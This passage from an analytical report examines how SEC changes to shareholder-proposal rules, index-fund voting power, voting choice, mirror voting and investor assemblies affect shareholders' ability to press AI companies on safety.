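The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal (McRitchie 2026, *Lobby Day*). James McRitchie, who brought the Delaware case against Meta's directors, opposes the change. Critics of the rule say that all shareholders bear the costs while a few activists get the benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Restore Corporate Discipline by Reining in Shareholder Proposals* argues that people with tiny stakes take up the time of boards, lawyers and managers. Ten proponents submitted a substantial majority of the roughly 800 proposals in the 2025 season. Proposals on social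 subjects seldom pass, and no AI proposal has passed at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta.

The cost is trivial for the biggest AI companies. Microsoft was worth about $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, so a proposal that cost it $49,000 would pay for itself by raising the company's value by one part in 70 million. Cost is a better argument against proposals at small companies. At any company, the directors' attention may be worth more than the money spent on printing and lawyers.

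McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits. He cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that a company's shares rose by about 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. They studied close votes, which makes the result fairly convincing, but the proposals mostly concerned matters such as takeover defences. The result is good evidence for keeping shareholders' right to make proposals, but it provides almost no evidence about the value of a report on AI.

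Both sides agree that proposals helped to spread majority voting in director elections. Green America's *Don't Let the SEC Silence Shareholders* also credits them with annual director elections and wider reporting of carbon emissions. A low vote total doesn't prove that a proposal achieved nothing. The AFL-CIO's agreements with Disney and Comcast, for example, would have been harder to win if the companies could have ignored its AI proposals.

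Early letters to the SEC came mostly from individuals and from investors who use Rule 14a-8. The comment file for the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) includes letters sent within a week by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, Trillium Asset Management and the Presbyterian Church. None of the letters dated September 19 to 23 came from the Big Three, but large institutions usually write close to the deadline, which was November 20.

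As of December 1, the SEC had not taken its final vote, which could come before the spring 2027 meetings. Experts in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) suggest that opponents could then ask a court to pause the change. Campaigners have until about Christmas to submit a proposal to Alphabet, because proposals are normally due 120 days before the anniversary of the company's last proxy statement, which it filed on April 24. They would be submitting it under a rule that may no longer exist when shareholders vote. McRitchie wants the SEC to let the current rule govern proposals that shareholders have already submitted.

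### A campaigner's own ballot

Without Rule 14a-8, a campaigner could still raise a proposal at the meeting if state law and the company's bylaws allowed it. But to have any chance of winning, the campaigner would first have to send shareholders its own proxy statement and voting card. *Shareholder Advocates Are Fighting the Wrong Battle on Rule 14a-8* (2026) calls the cost of doing so prohibitive for a single shareholder.

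Large organisations have managed to get proposals voted on by sending out their own materials. In 2024 the AFL-CIO and the United Mine Workers sent materials for five advisory proposals to holders of at least half the shares of Warrior Met Coal. Under federal rule 14a-4(c), the company then could not use its general authority to vote other shareholders' proxies against the proposals unless it listed the proposals on its own proxy card. The company listed them, so all its shareholders could vote on them.

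The SEC proposes to remove that pressure too. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains that a company could leave the proposal off its proxy card and still vote the proxies it receives. The company would have to describe the proposal briefly, say how it intended to vote, and provide a box that shareholders could tick to withhold their votes. One box could cover every omitted proposal.

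Suppose shareholders vote 80 of a company's 100 shares, and the owners of 50 want an independent AI safety test. Supporters who own 30 shares return the campaigner's card. Those who own the other 20 don't want to deal with a second form, so they return the company's card, as do the owners of the remaining 30 shares. If the owners of 10 of the 50 shares on the company's card tick the box, the company votes the other 40 against the proposal. It loses by 40 to 30, although the owners of most of the shares voted wanted it.

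Atkins says the box gives shareholders more control, because today they can't refuse this authority to a company that has it. That is true, but the default favours management, and few small investors are likely to notice the box. The Big Three's stewardship teams would notice it, and could return the campaigner's card if they wanted the proposal to pass. Campaigners would therefore depend on large institutions even more than they do now.

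### Delaware, Texas and company bylaws

State law would decide whether shareholders could make advisory proposals. Delaware law is unclear on this, because its courts have ruled on binding bylaws but not directly on advisory votes. Atkins suggested in an October 2025 speech, *Keynote Address by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Company Appeal*, that a Delaware company might be able to exclude advisory proposals on the ground that shareholders have no right to vote on them. Nearly every AI proposal has been advisory, and a binding one requiring a board to develop AI in a particular way would probably be invalid.

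Texas is stricter. Since 2025 it has let eligible companies require a shareholder who submits a proposal to have owned $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the company, for at least six months. These companies can also require the shareholder to seek votes from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The religious investors behind Microsoft's human-rights proposal, who together own more than $300 million of its stock, could easily meet a $1 million test. They would find it much harder to reach holders of two thirds of the voting power in a company as large as Microsoft.

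Atkins expects states to develop better rules as they compete to attract companies. Webb and Gambetta report fears that this competition will instead become a "race to bottom". Boards usually choose where a company incorporates, which gives states a reason to please directors. But shareholders normally have to approve a move, so index managers could vote against moving to a state whose rules they disliked.

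A company could also adopt a bylaw giving shareholders the right to make proposals. Proxy access, which lets long-term shareholders put their own director candidates on the company's ballot, is a precedent. A court struck down an SEC rule on proxy access in 2011, but the practice later spread from six companies to about 800. Shareholders achieved much of this by filing proposals under Rule 14a-8, so they would have to win a similar right without relying on such proposals. A board that grants the right in a bylaw can often remove it without a shareholder vote.

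Microsoft made a more limited commitment in September 2026, when it agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). This should cover its annual meeting in December 2027, so campaigners would have another chance there if the human-rights proposal fails on December 8. The promise is useful because Microsoft has no controlling founder and its shareholders have given AI proposals relatively high support. But it is temporary, and once it expires, a Delaware decision in favour of advisory proposals wouldn't bind Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington state.

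### Would the pressure move to directors?

Shareholders would keep their votes on directors, executive pay and mergers. They could still nominate rival candidates, meet the board, or ask other investors to vote against particular directors. The last option, called a "vote no" campaign, is the closest substitute for a proposal because it doesn't require adding a new item or a rival candidate to the ballot.

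Some campaigners have already responded to excluded proposals by opposing directors. In October 2025 Microsoft excluded a proposal by John Chevedden, a frequent filer, for an independent chairman. It did so without waiting for the SEC staff, who were absent during the government shutdown. Chevedden then urged shareholders to vote against the head of the board's governance committee, according to BCLP's *Shareholder Proposal Strategies During Government Shutdown Or Post-shutdown Bottleneck* (2025). A union-backed campaign at Amazon in 2026, which was also partly about excluded proposals, fell far short of removing a director.

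Index managers could make such campaigns much more powerful. Their most successful campaign, for more women on boards, relied on votes against directors and needed no shareholder proposals. But it also relied on advance warnings. A manager that gives such warnings could now lose its passive status, and Vanguard has promised not to give them. A director who loses votes without a warning may not know whether the reason was AI, pay or poor attendance.

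A proposal also lets a manager ask for one change without trying to remove any directors. Today, a manager that trusts Microsoft's directors but wants an outside safety test can vote for the directors and for a proposal requesting the test. Without the proposal, the manager could only use its vote to press for the test by opposing directors it trusts. The Big Three rarely oppose directors over anything as specific as AI, so they would probably support the directors and raise the test in a private meeting, if at all.

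At Alphabet and Meta, the founders have enough votes to keep directors in office even when most other shareholders oppose them. Shareholder proposals there mainly show what the other shareholders think, and campaigners would lose the only part of the ballot where they can put a specific question about AI to those shareholders.

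## Should three asset managers hold this power?

If the Big Three could make Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia slow down, a few fund managers would have power over AI that no voter gave them. Their critics want to take votes away from them or divide the votes among savers. Most of these remedies would also weaken any shareholder check on AI companies. A panel of savers chosen by lot might preserve that check, but it would still leave out everyone who owns no funds.

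### The case against a private check

In *The Future of Corporate Governance Part I*, the Harvard law professor John Coates warned of a "problem of twelve", in which about twelve people would soon have practical power over most American public companies without needing a majority of the shares. Coates argues that index funds increasingly hold the "median vote", which decides the result when other shareholders are split. He calls this a problem of legitimacy and accountability "of the first order".

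Another law professor, Dorothy Lund, doubts that the managers would use the power well. In *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2017), she argues that index funds have little financial reason to study each company, so they apply cheap, uniform rules and dilute the votes of investors who have studied it. She suggests that lawmakers consider barring index funds from voting. Her argument is especially relevant to AI, since a stewardship team that can't judge a model's safety would help decide whether its maker should release it.

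Conservative politicians object to the managers' aims. In 2023 fifteen Republican state finance officials accused BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, of sacrificing returns to his climate agenda and of profiting from China at the expense of American security. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) point out in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* that the first complaint puts returns ahead of values, while the second does the opposite. A manager that tried to slow American AI companies could expect both complaints.

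The Big Three use discretion when they vote, although fund managers often say they have none because their duty is to maximise returns. On 100 environmental and social proposals at very large companies between 2021 and 2023, all three voted the same way only 31% of the time. BlackRock supported 73% of the proposals on civil rights and racial equity, while Vanguard opposed all of them. The three firms own nearly the same shares, so these differences must come from their own judgement.

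The strongest objection may be that somebody else could take over the power. Hart and colleagues warn that politicians can get what they want by pressuring a few fund managers instead of passing a law. A White House that wanted AI sooner could pressure the same three firms to vote against cautious directors. Increasing the firms' influence to make AI safer would therefore also give a tool to people who want less caution.

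### Compared with whom?

The alternative to index managers is often one founder. Mark Zuckerberg alone casts most of the votes at Meta, and savers can't replace him by switching funds, as they can an index manager. Florida's chief financial officer, Jimmy Patronis, called it "undemocratic" for asset managers to use their power to influence society, but Hart and colleagues note that he didn't object to rich individuals doing so.

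Index managers also have narrower power than a founder or a board. They can block a merger or help replace a director, but they can't order a company to build anything. At Exxon, their votes helped elect three new directors against the board's wishes. In Harvard Law School's *Outsized control and outsized risk*, Coates describes the company's later spending on carbon storage as "kind of a radical change", although Exxon also went on to produce more oil.

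Some private check seems better than none. That argument is most persuasive at Meta and Alphabet, but the managers have too few votes there to provide a check. At Microsoft and Nvidia they have enough votes, but many other shareholders also have votes, and the boards already have to satisfy those shareholders.

### Whom do the managers answer to?

Savers can in principle punish a manager by leaving, but many own index funds through a 401(k) plan at work. Hart and colleagues observe that the other funds in these plans tend to be more expensive and less diversified. To leave Vanguard over its votes on AI, such a saver would have to find out how it voted and then accept a worse investment.

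A fund's directors can limit the manager's authority to vote, but they are responsible for the fund, not the public. BlackRock and State Street also have shareholders of their own. Both companies are in the S&P 500, so the Big Three's index funds are among those shareholders.

Regulators and politicians have had more visible influence. The SEC's 2025 guidance changed how the managers talk to companies, and the coal lawsuit led Vanguard to promise not to try to direct companies' strategy. Elected officials are at least accountable to voters, but the attorneys general of a few states answer only to voters in those states.

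Many people whom AI could harm have no say in how these managers use their power. Hart and colleagues distinguish a manager's internal legitimacy, in the eyes of its investors, from its external legitimacy, in the eyes of the public. Giving savers more say improves only internal legitimacy. It gives no say to people who own no funds, or to most people outside the United States. Even among savers, influence is proportional to the amount invested, so someone with $1 million in a fund has a hundred times the influence of someone with $10,000.

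### What voting choice has changed

All three managers now offer voting choice. If investors with a tenth of a fund's money choose a policy that favours environmental and social proposals, the fund votes a tenth of its Nvidia shares that way. The manager's own policy applies to everyone who doesn't choose.

At BlackRock, $3.96 trillion of the $8.79 trillion in index equity was eligible for the programme in June 2026, and clients with $923 billion were using it. That is 10.5% of the total, slightly less than the 11% that Bebchuk and Hirst calculated for 2022, even though BlackRock has since opened the programme to some small savers. Large clients can write their own voting policies or direct individual votes. Others choose from 16 outside policies, including Catholic, climate and trade-union ones, but none is specifically about AI.

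Participation has grown faster at Vanguard, whose coal settlement obliges it to promote voting choice, though from a much lower base. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors with $151 billion took part in 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page lists nearly 22 million eligible investors with almost $4 trillion, so about 2% of the investors and 4% of the money took part. Vanguard plans to include all its U.S. equity index funds in 2027.

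| Policy chosen, by share of participating money at Vanguard | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Vanguard's own policy for the fund | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones, focused on shareholder wealth | | | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis, environmental and social | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Copy other shareholders | | | 0.5% | 1% |
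| Don't vote | 2% | 2% | | |

The Glass Lewis policy's share could have fallen without savers changing their minds, because one of the three funds in the programme in 2023 was an environmental and social fund, and the funds added later attracted different investors. The share is also measured in dollars, so larger investors count for more. Among Vanguard's direct clients in 2025, the policy attracted 40% of the participating money of those with less than $100,000 and 13% for those with more than $5 million, according to Vanguard (2025).

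State Street's programme began in 2022 with large clients in separate accounts and later included some small savers, who choose from a fixed list. Hart and colleagues report that State Street doesn't publish the percentage of small savers who enrol.

Savers say they want more influence than they use. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) cites a survey for Vanguard in which 85% of investors thought managers should consider their preferences. Hart and colleagues attribute the gap to "rational apathy", meaning that learning about hundreds of companies isn't worth a saver's time because one saver's choice will almost never decide a vote.

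Employers may also make the choice for savers. Nearly 80 sponsors of retirement plans take part in Vanguard's programme on behalf of more than a million workers, whose votes now follow the policy their employer's plan selected instead of Vanguard's. Hart and colleagues add that if many savers did choose, power would pass to the proxy advisers who write the policies. All 16 of BlackRock's outside policies come from three firms: Egan-Jones, Glass Lewis and ISS.

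Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026), drawing on their experience advising companies, report in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* that voting choice has so far not meaningfully changed how any of the Big Three's shares are voted.

### If a third of the shares moved

Suppose a company has 100 shares and Vanguard can vote 9 of them, about the same percentage as it holds in Nvidia. Shareholders, including Vanguard, vote 80 shares in all. If Vanguard votes all 9 for an AI safety proposal, the proposal needs more than 31 of the other 71 votes, or about 44%, to pass.

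Now suppose that a third of Vanguard's block, 3 shares, moves to voting choice and splits evenly, so those votes cancel out. Vanguard can still swing 6 shares, or 7.5% of the votes cast instead of 11.3%, and the proposal needs 46% of the other votes to pass. If the three managers held 20 shares between them and the same happened at each, they could still swing about 13, and the proposal would need 39% of the other votes, up from 33%.

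The managers would therefore lose a third of their influence and keep enough to decide close votes. But assuming an even split favors campaigners. If the 3 shares followed the 2026 choices at Vanguard, 38% would vote with the board, 22% would follow the Egan-Jones policy, which would probably oppose the proposal too, and only 12% would follow the Glass Lewis policy. In that case, voting choice would hinder Vanguard if it wanted safety tests. But Vanguard has supported none of the AI proposals in its published record, so voting choice would slightly help campaigners by giving them 12% of the 3 shares instead of none.

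### What if index funds didn't vote?

On December 1, 2026, the SEC made it easier for index managers to stop voting. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* says a manager and a fund may agree that the manager won't vote at all, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. The manager must fully disclose the arrangement, and the fund must give informed consent. Many people had read the existing rule as requiring index funds to vote.

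Defenders of the managers' votes argue that company executives would gain power if the funds didn't vote. This depends on whether the funds abstain or stay away from the meeting. Under Delaware's default rule, a proposal needs a majority of the shares present at the meeting, so an abstention counts against it. If 80 shares are present and index funds abstain with 20 of them, the proposal needs more than 40 of the other 60, just as if the funds had opposed it. If those 20 shares are absent, it needs more than 30 of the 60.

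The effect of abstaining also depends on how the managers would have voted. The 2024 proposal on AI at Netflix got 43% of the vote, with Vanguard and State Street opposed. Without their votes, support would have been about 51%, so abstaining would have helped the campaigners. At Meta, on the other hand, if the Big Three had abstained in 2026, Zuckerberg's share of the votes counted on shareholder proposals would have risen from 69% to about 75%.

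Meetings also need a quorum. Hu and colleagues estimate that about 3% of meetings would have lacked a quorum without index funds, according to a September revision cited by the SEC. Their first estimate was one in ten.

### Copying the other shareholders

Under mirror voting, index funds' shares would still count, but their managers would not choose how to vote them. If 60% of the other shareholders' votes favoured a proposal, a fund would cast 60% of its votes in favour. The law professor Jonathan Macey defends the idea in *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), arguing that index funds erode the accountability that American markets depend on.

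Hu and colleagues recalculated 644,954 votes from 2005 to 2025 as if index funds had voted this way. Only 12 results would have changed, compared with 1,996 if the funds had not voted. None of the 12 was a director election, and ten favoured management.

The calculation that makes mirror voting look almost harmless assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way. State Street's campaign for women on boards relied on the threat of votes against directors. An index manager couldn't make such a threat under mirror voting, and recounting past results wouldn't show this loss. For a check on AI companies, losing the threat matters more than the 12 results.

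Mirror voting, in which index funds vote their shares in the same proportions as other shareholders, would give those shareholders more influence. If 80 shares are voted, 20 of them by index funds, an activist with 5 shares has 6.3% of the votes. If the index funds mirrored the other votes, the activist would in effect have 5 of 60, or 8.3%. The added influence could go to a fund campaigning for AI safety or to one like Starboard Value, which has pressed a company to adopt AI faster. *House of Mirrors* (Lund and Talley, 2026) examines how mirror voting could change shareholders' strategic behaviour.

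*Mirroring the Market* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes an extreme case in which an index fund that must mirror other shareholders' votes owns 50 of a company's 100 shares. If only one of the other 50 shares is voted, and it is voted in favour, the fund must cast all 50 of its votes in favour too, so the holder of that one share decides the result. Hu and colleagues found little sign of this problem in real votes, even where turnout was lowest.

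The INDEX Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2022 and reintroduced in 2025, would combine mirror voting with voting choice. The largest fund families would have to follow any voting instructions their investors gave, and vote the remaining shares in proportion to the rest of the market. The managers could still meet with companies but would have no votes of their own to back up a request. Lund and Robertson point out that the 2022 version covered any fund that tracks an index, including some whose managers make quite active choices.

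The White House reportedly considered a different rule in 2025, under which large index managers would vote all their shares in proportion to the instructions of clients who chose to vote. If clients took part at the rate Vanguard's do now, the owners of 4% of the eligible money would decide how the other 96% is voted. The block of votes would stay large, but a small and mostly pro-management group would control it.

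### Capping the stakes

In 2017 Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed a limit on common ownership. An investor with shares in several competitors in a concentrated industry could own no more than 1% of that industry. The limit would not apply to investors that held only one of the competitors, or to stand-alone index funds that stayed purely passive, with no influence over the companies.

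If regulators treated cloud computing as such an industry, BlackRock could sell about seven eighths of its Microsoft stake, worth roughly $250 billion, and similar fractions of its stakes in Amazon and Alphabet. Most index funds would presumably choose passivity instead and give up their say on AI, because they couldn't track the S&P 500 otherwise.

A manager that kept a large stake in Microsoft alone would still have votes but less reason to want caution. In the earlier safety-delay example, an owner of both companies lost 3 and an owner of only one lost 10. The cap would remove the financial motive for softer competition, as intended, but that motive is also part of the case for relying on index managers to slow an AI race.

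### Must legitimacy cost power?

Under voting choice, savers' votes cancel out only when savers disagree. If a fraction *p* of the shares that savers direct supports a proposal and the rest oppose it, the net vote in favour is 2*p* − 1 of those shares. That is zero when the shares split evenly and 60% when four fifths support the proposal. A manager could offer a policy that supports independent tests of powerful AI models and see how many savers choose it. But the manager would still decide which policies to offer, and Hart and colleagues think this matters more than savers' choice among them.

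One proposed alternative is an "investor assembly". Each autumn a large index fund would choose 150 of its investors by lot, with larger investors more likely to be drawn. The members would meet for a weekend to choose topics, spend a month learning about them with help from experts, and meet again to write voting guidelines. Each member would have one vote, and a guideline would need 60% support. At first the fund could overrule the assembly if it explained why in detail. At Hart and colleagues' estimate of $4,400 per member, meeting in person would cost about $660,000, plus the cost of organising it.

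If an assembly asked for outside safety tests, the fund could vote for them with all its shares except those of investors who had opted out. The power would then be more legitimate and almost as concentrated as before. This is the best answer to the claim that accountability must weaken the check, but it favors the managers' existing policy, which an assembly would often leave in place. If nobody changed their mind, a position held by 49% of investors would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the 60% threshold, and one held by 55% would have only about a 10% chance.

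An assembly also couldn't remove the legal limits. Hart and colleagues suggest that it could ask funds to file shareholder proposals, but Vanguard has promised not to file any. Asking several competing AI companies to delay their models would carry the same antitrust risk whether a steward or 150 savers proposed it.

An assembly would not represent the public either. A manager could invite people who own no funds, including people abroad, but its legal duty would still be to the fund's investors.
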